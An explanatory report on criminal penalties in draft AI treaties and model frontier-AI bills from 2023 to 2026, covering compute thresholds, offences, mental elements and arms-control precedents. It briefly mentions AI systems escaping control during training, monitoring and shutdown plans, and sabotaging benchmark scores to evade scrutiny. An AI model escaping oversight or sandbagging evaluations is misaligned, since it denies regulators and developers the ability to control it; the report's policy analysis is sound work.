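# Criminal penalties in draft AI treaties and model frontier AI bills, 2023–2026

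## What the drafts are and how a ban becomes a crime

Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes and a handful of legislators have written draft treaties and bills to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Some drafts would require developers to obtain a licence. Others would cap the computing power that goes into a single system, or forbid artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that broadly exceeds human abilities. The drafters worry that people could lose control of such systems and that this could kill very large numbers of people. They disagree about whether someone who breaks the rules should face prison, a fine, or whatever penalty each national government chooses.

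By September 2026, there were bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports. Neither has become law, and no state has adopted any of the draft treaties. The prison terms in these texts are therefore proposals, and their wording can still change.

### The kinds of text and their legal force

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds each state only once it consents, usually by signing and then ratifying. A draft treaty by a private author binds nobody. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, is an early example. Even if governments ratified it, the duties would fall on states. Under Article II, each state party "undertakes to prohibit" AI systems above a set size. A company director who ignored the limit would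 not have broken the treaty, because neither the director nor the company is a party to it. To punish the director, the state would need implementing legislation, the national law by which it carries out its treaty duties.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also places its duties on states. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses. They expect that in practice the contents would be divided among several treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a separate draft agreement in November 2025.

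A model bill is a draft statute that an outside group offers to legislators. It has no legal force unless a legislator introduces it and the legislature passes it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote one in 2024 and another in 2025. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group calls the newer text a template, hopes that congressional offices will use "some or all" of it, and does not insist on being credited.

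The British text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also began with an outside group, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the drafting. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, then introduced the bill in the House of Commons as a private member's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Brown (2023) explains in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* that such bills come from MPs or peers who are not government ministers, and that most fail. Introducing one is easy, because one route allows any Member who has given notice to do so without making a speech, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Presentation Bill)*.

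Sobel was due to present his bill on 8 September 2026. That day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for second reading, when the Commons first debates the principle of a bill. That debate may not have taken place, because five days after that date *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate as the first on the subject. The government's own effort is diplomatic. In 10 Downing Street's *We need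 to draw a line in the sand*, dated 1 December, Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI.

In the United States, a bill goes to a committee after a member of either chamber of Congress introduces it. It becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, when Sanders's office described it as forthcoming legislation. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Senate bill went to the committee on commerce, science and transportation, and the House bill went to the committee on oversight and government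 reform.

The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) noted, while both versions were still in committee, that Democrats had won both chambers in the November midterms. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They would do so under a president whose Executive Order 14409, The Standard reports, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

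Sanders and Casar's description of superintelligence changed within weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their release on introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes one that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only matches human performance fits the first description, but fits the second only if it could also destroy or disempower humanity. In Britain, ControlAI's draft of May 2026 is not the version that Parliament printed, but its definition of superintelligence matches, almost word for word, the one that Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes from the introduced bill.

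### The parts of a criminal offence

A court can convict someone of violating a ban on building superintelligence only if the law defines the forbidden conduct, the mental element (the state of mind that the prosecution must prove), who can commit the offence, and the penalty. Some authority must also have the power to bring the case. ControlAI's May 2026 draft is a useful example because it contains most of these parts, though not all of them work.

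Sections 7 and 9 of the draft forbid developing, deploying or operating an ASI system. Section 3 defines this as a system that could cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Prosecution would probably come too late if it had to wait for a finished system, so the draft also covers earlier steps, which it calls ASI precursors. Section 14, for example, makes it an offence to intentionally engage in automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI.

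Section 7 requires intention or reckless disregard. Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, and legal systems differ on whether the person must have been aware of it. Section 8 does not always require awareness, because it covers someone who failed to give due consideration to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted otherwise. A developer who never thought about the danger could therefore be guilty. Section 13 requires even less than section 8. A person who fails to take the precautions that ministers prescribe commits an offence unless they had a reasonable excuse, and the prosecution need not prove that they intended to build anything dangerous.

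Companies and partnerships can commit these offences as well as human beings, because section 36 counts them all as persons. The draft provides prison for individuals and fines for organisations, since a company cannot be imprisoned. Section 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for someone else's offence or who take part in activities that contribute to it. An engineer on such a project would have a defence only by showing that they did not intend to take part in conduct of that kind, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

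The draft attaches a penalty to the wrong provision. Section 20 sets a fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) only requires the Secretary of State to review an official assessment. The offence of ignoring the precautions is two subsections later. Lawyers would presumably correct the mistake before enactment, but as the text stands, a defendant could argue that the offence carries no penalty.

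The draft also does not name a special prosecutor. The Home Secretary would send inspectors and issue notices, and the ordinary prosecuting authorities, such as the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, would presumably handle criminal cases.

### One breach, three responses

The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed. Deploying one without approval would be comparable to operating a powerful AI system without a required licence.

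If the law makes this a crime, investigators gather evidence and a prosecutor brings a charge. In British and American courts, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, including any mental element of the offence, such as that the managers knew they had no licence. A conviction can lead to a fine for the company and, if the statute allows it, prison for the managers.

A civil penalty is money that an authority or a court orders a company to pay without a criminal conviction. The standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal case, and the statute often doesn't require proof of the company's state of mind, so showing that it had no licence is enough. Nobody goes to prison for the breach, however large the penalty. The word "fine" can refer to a civil or a criminal penalty, because a convicted company also pays a fine.

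A regulator's order requires the company to switch the system off until it has a licence, but it need not punish anyone for the weeks already past. Under section 29 of ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could direct a developer to stop an activity because a system's abilities were approaching a dangerous level, whether or not the developer had broken any rule. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give its proposed international agency a similar power to pause a training run that showed worrisome capabilities.

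The British draft combines all three. Building superintelligence is a crime, a supplier of computing power who fails to keep required records faces a civil penalty of unstated size, and a suspension notice can halt an activity at once. Under section 30, anyone who disobeys a notice or direction without reasonable excuse commits an offence that can lead to prison. A developer might therefore be prosecuted for defying the regulator even if nobody could prove an attempt to build superintelligence.

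### Training compute and compute thresholds

Several drafts regulate AI systems by their training compute rather than their capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and usually written as a power of ten. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule, a licence requirement or a ban applies. If Anyone Builds It puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, at 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would take about twelve days. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because chips seldom run at full speed.

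Both that treaty and Miotti's would ban training above 10^24, while the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems that took at least 10^25. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and hours used. But compute is only an indirect measure of what the law targets. Miotti calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies" in his treaty and expects dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improve.

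The counting rules also differ. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, whereas the later treaty uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. ControlAI's draft instead uses "compute" to mean the capacity of AI hardware that someone holds or supplies, and it sets no numerical ceiling on training.

### The main texts and the positions behind them

| Text | Drafter | Date | Kind of text | Status in late 2026 |
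|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti | 2023 | Draft treaty | Proposal; no state has adopted it |
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Center for AI Policy | 2024 | US model bill | Template; not law |
| Responsible AI Act of 2025 | Center for AI Policy | April 2025 | US model bill | Template; not law |
| Annotated treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | If Anyone Builds It | 2025 | Draft treaty | Illustrative draft; no state has adopted it |
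| MIRI agreement | MIRI | November 2025 | Draft international agreement | Proposal; no state has adopted it |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI | Draft May 2026; introduced September 2026 | UK private member's bill | Not law; no government backing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Announced 3 September 2026; introduced 23 and 24 September | Bill in both chambers of the US Congress | In committee in November; not law |

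These texts, together with bills that use only financial penalties, represent three positions on punishment. One is that individuals should face prison. The British bill and the Sanders–Casar bill allow prison sentences for building banned systems, and American model bills allow them for defying a licensing regime. Sanders and Casar defend their maximum sentence by comparing it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

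Under the draft treaties, each government would promise to prevent the forbidden work within its borders, and its legislature would choose whether to use prison, fines or other means. This is compatible with a national criminal law, and ControlAI presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

Other drafts would rely on fines and create no new crime. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, a US Senate bill from September 2025, a violator would pay at least $1 million for each day the violation continued, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial guide to the bill.

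## Draft treaties that leave punishment to national law

The main draft treaties on advanced AI set detailed limits on training, and the more recent ones also limit chips and research. None of them specifies a criminal offence or a sentence, so national legislatures would decide both.

Miotti's 2023 treaty is the oldest of these texts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed in 2025. In November of that year, MIRI's technical governance team set out a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Its second version, of 17 November 2025, shares so much wording with the book's treaty that the two are closer to variants of one proposal than to independent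 drafts. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as one example of what states could sign. A version with the same title as the 2025 draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026.

### Limits on training

Under Miotti's treaty, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 operations, a level he calls the Moratorium Threshold. Above 10^21 operations, the Danger Threshold, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. States would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they took to build. He defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human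 performance in most or all domains.

The ban on possession could affect many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Miotti counts operations differently, so his rule might cover different models, but a state that followed it literally would have to forbid people to keep copies of such models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, so their agreement focuses on preventing large modifications. It bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations.

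Both 2025 drafts ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some existing models used more than that, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. The drafters set the limit low because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.

The two drafts differ most on training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where the same run could be lawful under one draft and unlawful under the other. Under the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a state would report a planned run to a new International Superintelligence Agency, and the run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

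### Limits on chips and research

The 2025 drafts also limit AI chip clusters outside monitored facilities to the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could thus carry out a run that required approval, but a run that the agreement banned outright would be slow. Miotti's treaty sets no such limit on chips and only requires states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware.

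A cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 10^23 in two years. Miotti proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and lowering them. The 2025 drafts would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

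The book's treaty defines this Restricted Research broadly, to include better methods for building frontier models, training spread across many sites or suited to consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The MIRI agreement more narrowly restricts work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify, and it expressly permits research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. In both drafts, an international body would sort Restricted Research into Banned Research, which states must prevent, and Controlled Research, which they must monitor.

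| Provision | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Systems above 10^24 operations | New training above 10^24; post-training above 10^23 | New training above 10^24; post-training above 10^23 |
| Oversight below the ban | Regulation from 10^21 | Reporting to an international agency from 10^22 | Written approval by US and Chinese inspectors from 10^22 |
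| Unmonitored chips | No cap; states report large concentrations | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research | No separate research ban | Broad categories of AI and chip research | Research that advances towards ASI or undermines verification |
| Duty towards people and companies | Prohibit, regulate and enforce | Prohibit and prevent; penalise Restricted Research | Prohibit and prevent; penalise Restricted Research |
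| Offence or sentence named | None | None | None |

### What states would have to do to violators

Article V of Miotti's treaty requires each state to take "appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty". Article XI makes each state responsible for imposing its own regulations on developers whose work could threaten national or global security. Neither article mentions penalties. A government could arguably comply by withdrawing licences and closing data centres without charging anyone with a crime.

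Miotti's most specific duty concerning individuals, in Article II, would require governments to investigate credible threats and report to the United Nations Security Council anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI. The Council can impose sanctions but is not a criminal court, so any prosecution would still depend on national law.

Article IX, which is almost the same in both 2025 drafts, would require each state to have a domestic agency penalise researchers and organisations that conduct Restricted Research. The penalties must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and sufficient to deter, and each state must change its laws where necessary to allow them. The article does not define an offence, specify a mental element, or set a minimum or maximum sentence. A state could choose prison, but it could also argue that large fines were enough. Since the power goes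 to an agency rather than a court, the wording fits a civil penalty better than a prison term.

The drafters also considered prison. The notes to the treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that, if penalties need to be severe, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could serve as a template. It allowed death or imprisonment for people who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They write that penalties "may need to be severe" and mention the fines and imprisonment in the same Act, but add that the precedent may not apply directly. The provisions they cite are an imperfect template because they punish people for disclosing information, and so would not cover a researcher who develops a banned training method and tells nobody.

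In a footnote, Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. The agreement contains no such offence, and adding it to the Rome Statute would require changing that treaty.

Article IX's duty to penalise covers Restricted Research, but not illegal training runs or hidden chips. Other articles require states to prohibit those activities and not to permit them, but don't mention penalties. A company that trained a model with 10^25 operations, using only well-known methods, would exceed the training limit tenfold, yet might have done no Restricted Research. Its government would have to stop the run, but Article IX would not clearly require the government to punish the company.

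The same article is also too broad. Read literally, it would require states to penalise researchers for all Restricted Research, including Controlled Research, which another article allows under state monitoring. The drafters presumably meant to penalise only Banned Research and Controlled Research that avoids monitoring. A legislature would have to make that distinction before it could write a fair offence.

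### The model in arms control

Arms-control treaties face a similar problem, because they bind states but companies and individuals can also make weapons. Some treaties therefore require each state to pass its own criminal laws.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the clearest example. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, and to enact "penal legislation", or criminal law, against such activity. The party must also apply that law to its own nationals when they act abroad, which is relevant to cross-border AI cases. The Convention does not set sentences, so each legislature decides the maximum prison term.

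Article 5 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, contains a similar duty. Parties must take legal, administrative and other measures, "including the imposition of penal sanctions", to prevent and suppress forbidden activities by people under their jurisdiction or on territory they control. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the duty binds none of them. A treaty on AI would have the same weakness if the United States or China stayed out.

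Other arms-control treaties are less specific. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires parties to take necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons, but does not mention criminal law. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does not require parties to punish individuals. The 2025 AI drafts fall between the biological and chemical conventions. They use the words "prohibit and prevent" for superintelligence as a whole, but require penalties only for research.

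Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among his models, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 2023 proposal for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. But he left out the Convention's requirement that parties enact penal legislation. A one-sentence clause modelled on Article VII would have required every party to make it a crime to breach his compute cap and left sentencing to national law.

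### From a treaty duty to a prison sentence

Scher and colleagues cite the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for controlling private companies under a treaty. The Act also shows how an international duty can lead to a prison sentence:

1. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997 and so accepted the duty in Article VII.
2. Congress passed the Implementation Act in October 1998, about eighteen months later.
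3. The Act added section 229 to the federal criminal code. This makes it a crime for a person knowingly to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, among other acts.
4. Section 229A sets the punishment. A court can impose a fine, imprisonment for any term of years, or both. If the crime causes a death, the punishment is life imprisonment or death.
5. A federal prosecutor brings a charge under section 229. If the defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts, a judge chooses a sentence within those limits.

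The prosecutor relies on the statute throughout. The defendant's sentence depends on choices Congress made, including the word "knowingly" and the Act's separate civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

Courts can also narrow a statute that follows a treaty too closely. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that Congress had not clearly intended the Act to reach an ordinary local assault, despite the Act's very broad definition of a chemical weapon.

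If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes the definition of AI in its draft treaty as "possibly too broad" and says it needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. If a legislature copied the definition into its criminal code, the courts would have to decide which software the offence covered.

The legislature would also have to turn duties on the state into rules for people. For a ban on training above 10^24 operations, it would need to decide whether to punish the company, its directors, the engineers who ran the training, or the cloud provider that supplied the chips. It would also have to decide whether the offence requires knowledge of the limit or could be committed through a careless miscount, and then set a penalty. Under the 2025 drafts, unauthorised development beyond the training limits is assumed, for the purposes of the treaty, to have the aim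 of creating superintelligence. If the same assumption applied in a criminal trial, the prosecution would not have to prove the defendant's purpose, and defence lawyers would almost certainly challenge it.

Changes to the treaty limits would also make national offences harder to draft. Under both 2025 drafts, the head of the international technical body could change a compute threshold or the boundary of Restricted Research immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the body's Executive Council approved it. A national offence that used a fixed figure of 10^24 could soon be out of date, but if it referred to the threshold in force, an international official could immediately change the scope of a crime. Legislators would probably have to require that changes be published and give researchers some time to stop, because a basic principle of criminal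 law is that people should be able to know what is forbidden before they act.

### Why the drafters leave the sentence open

None of the drafters argues at length for leaving penalties to national legislatures, but some points in their notes support it. Scher and colleagues present their text as an illustration, expect governments and experts to negotiate the actual treaty, and leave many details to later annexes. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which individual countries settled the details of inspections in separate agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Detailed criminal provisions would add more points to negotiate, since countries differ on, for example, whether a company can commit a crime.

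Sovereignty is another reason to leave punishment to national law. Scher and colleagues want to preserve as much national autonomy as possible, and they say their agreement centralises only the functions that must be central, such as maintaining the limits on AI research. They also note that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. A government might accept a compute limit but refuse to let other countries set its prison terms. Miotti's treaty leaves states similar freedom by letting them adopt stricter rules of their own.

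Countries also already have courts, police and prosecutors to enforce their criminal laws. An international court with power over individual AI researchers would need its own rules of evidence and some way to take suspects into custody. Using existing institutions is a considerable advantage for a treaty that its drafters want governments to be ready to adopt quickly.

The drafters also do not expect compliance to depend mainly on punishment. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on funding and publishing dangerous work would have a large effect by itself, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also recommend incentives, citing the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Offering new jobs to AI researchers who lose theirs because of the treaty might make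 them less tempted to join a secret project.

This argument is plausible for people with ordinary careers. It is weaker for a well-funded group that already intends to break the law, or for researchers who believe that building superintelligence first would save lives. A legislature that wanted to deter these people would still have to decide how severe to make its penalties.

### Uneven punishment

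One objection to leaving punishment to national law is that penalties would vary by country, and some governments would punish violations lightly or not at all. One state might punish a banned training run with ten years in prison, while its neighbour imposed a fine far smaller than the cost of the run. A company could then move its researchers to the neighbour, which might welcome them for the investment or because it wanted the technology itself.

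Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the objection some support. The Convention expressly requires criminal laws, but dozens of its 193 parties have not passed legislation that covers all the basic measures, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees it. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it will work. National laws would probably vary even more under an AI treaty with a vaguer duty, or with none.

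The 2025 drafts give other states some recourse against weak penalties. Because Article IX requires penalties sufficient to deter, another state could complain that a token fine breaches the treaty. Under Article XI of the MIRI agreement, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. If the dispute continued, the Executive Council could find a violation, require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

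The procedure would be weakest against the United States and China, the states that matter most. They would be the Executive Council's only initial members, and both would have to agree before it could act, so either could block a finding that its own penal law was too weak. The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better designed on this point. Its Council would have fifteen members and decide most questions by majority vote, so the others could outvote a great power with lenient penalties, though that power might refuse to join for this reason.

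The drafters could also reply that large training runs need thousands of chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. If inspectors can stop a run before it produces a dangerous model, it matters less whether the developer would have faced a fine or ten years in prison. This is a good answer for frontier training as companies do it today, but it works less well for research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with commonly available hardware could work on a different kind of AI, and that foreign intelligence services might not notice them.

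For projects of that size, the agreement depends more on individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people and track their employment. Whistleblowers would receive asylum, and states could not prosecute or imprison them for reporting a violation in good faith. These measures would raise the chance of catching a violator, but the treaty would still rely on the national government to impose a penalty.

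If a government refused to act, the 2025 drafts would eventually allow other states to do so. Article XII permits Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The drafters intend these as a last resort, normally after steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Such threats might persuade a government to stop a dangerous project, but they are a poor way to correct a lenient sentencing law, because few states would risk a war over a researcher being fined instead of imprisoned.

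A treaty could reduce the variation by listing the conduct that each state must criminalise and requiring that the maximum penalty be no lower than a set number of years, as European Union directives on crime often do. Judges could still impose a shorter sentence in a particular case. Such a treaty would be harder to negotiate, even for governments that favour one. The British bill, for example, would require ministers to seek an international agreement, but other countries might not accept Britain's view of how severely to punish a violation.

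## US model bills that license frontier AI and punish defiance of the regulator

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, defines crimes and sets prison terms for them, which the draft treaties leave to national legislatures. It would set up a federal agency to license the most capable AI systems, and people who knowingly defied the agency could face ten years or more in prison. Most of the crimes concern a developer's dealings with the agency, such as lying in an application or training a system after being refused permission. For those crimes, prosecutors would not have to prove that the system was dangerous.

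Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued for the bill in the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said that private AI companies lack the right incentives to address the risk fully, and that the government must be ready to intervene quickly in an emergency. The group worries about loss of control and about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It admits that its 2025 successor bill is ambitious by the standards of Congress, but describes it as "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

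### Which systems would need a permit

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the 2024 bill section by section. By his account, it sorts AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Initially, those whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Initially, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that meet no higher test | Register the training plan in advance and test the system every month |
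| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months of passage | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would set within 30 months |

Under section 7, a developer planning a medium-concern system would have to tell the agency who would train it, where, for what purpose, and the maximum compute they would use. If a monthly test then showed the system scoring 80% on any of the specified benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, so the developer would have to report the result and stop training.

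High-concern systems need separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a deployment permit covers one final version of a model and one set of users. A substantial change to any of these requires a new application. Adding "features" that the training permit did not mention also requires a new permit. Mowshowitz could not tell what counts as a feature. When he asked Google's Gemini model, its speculative answer was that even a new button for clearing the chat history might qualify. Improving a frontier model without a permit is a crime under the bill, so engineers would need a clearer definition.

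Section 8 lets developers of systems built for particular purposes, such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars, submit a form of less than two pages. They must still submit the form, so Green-Lowe overstated the provision in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* when he wrote that the bill "explicitly exempts" benign systems like weather models. He was replying to Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who had attacked the bill in that magazine. Mowshowitz objects to the list because he thinks a fast track should depend on what a system can do, and he doubts that image generators belong on the list.

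### How the agency would decide

The new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have a head whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. An application would go through these steps:

1. The developer submits its plans and pays a fee. Research, open-source and fast-track applicants are exempt from the fee.
2. The agency picks three officials at random to form a panel. The bill calls them AI Judges, though they are human beings. Private technical evaluators assist them.
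3. The panel scores the application and should reach a decision within 60 days. It can grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions.
4. A developer who loses can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the case afresh, and after that to the courts.

For a training permit, the panel would look at how well the developer can predict the system's capabilities, why the developer expects them to be safe, and how it would prevent the model from escaping during training. For deployment, the panel would ask for evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as intended, and for a plan to monitor it and shut it down. The agency could also require outside audits or insurance.

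The panel may also weigh the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz dislikes this because officials could refuse a company they distrust even if it met every written requirement. He suggests that an administration might deny Elon Musk a permit or keep out newcomers. He concedes that a regulator with no discretion would need much stricter rules, since some companies would look for ways around any fixed list. He would prefer more firm requirements and fewer scores.

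He also thinks the appeals protect against the wrong mistake. Appeals in criminal cases protect innocent people from punishment, but here the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous system, and the applicant gets several attempts at approval. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, points out that the bill partly remedies this by giving a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for being too lax.

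Developers would find it very hard to get a permit for a model with openly published weights. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer monitor the system, shut it down or prevent others from removing its safeguards. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model would fail five of the eight deployment considerations. Yet the bill requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic refusals. He regards this as evasive and thinks the bill's logic requires a ban on publishing the weights of high-concern models.

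### What the 2024 bill makes a crime

Section 15 creates felonies, which are serious crimes, and misdemeanours, which are lesser ones. Mowshowitz describes them as follows.

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permits** | | | |
| 15(b) | Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Open defiance of the refusal | 10–25 years |
| 15(b) | Violating the conditions of a permit | Knowledge | 10–25 years |
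| 15(c)(1) | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | None mentioned | 6 months to 1 year |
| 15(c)(2) | Failing to meet requirements | Recklessness | 6 months to 1 year |
| **Lying to the agency** | | | |
| 15(b) | Making false statements in an application | Knowledge | 10–25 years |
| 15(b) | Claiming an intention to take safety precautions | Fraud | 10–25 years |
| 15(c)(3) | Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowledge | 6 months to 1 year |
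| 15(c)(4) | Sabotaging a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny | Intention | 6 months to 1 year |
| **Emergencies** | | | |
| 15(b) | Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply | Open defiance of the order | 10–25 years |

He mentions fines for the misdemeanours but gives no amounts. He also does not say whether ten years is the minimum for every felony or the maximum for the least serious ones. The difference would matter a great deal to a defendant, because a judge normally cannot go below a statutory minimum but can choose any sentence up to a maximum.

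Mowshowitz broadly accepts the felonies. People would go to prison only if they knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them, and the government would have to prove it. He agrees that an engineer who disregarded a permit condition would often not deserve ten years, and hopes prosecutors would pursue the managers instead. But he considers that sentence reasonable for someone who defies the rules to train a system that could threaten human survival.

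His objections concern the misdemeanours. Training a system after being refused a permit is a felony, but using or improving one without ever applying for a permit is a misdemeanour. If a developer applied, was refused and went ahead anyway, its managers would risk at least a decade in prison, while managers who never applied would risk a year. A developer who expected a refusal would thus be safer not applying, although a licensing law should reward people for coming forward.

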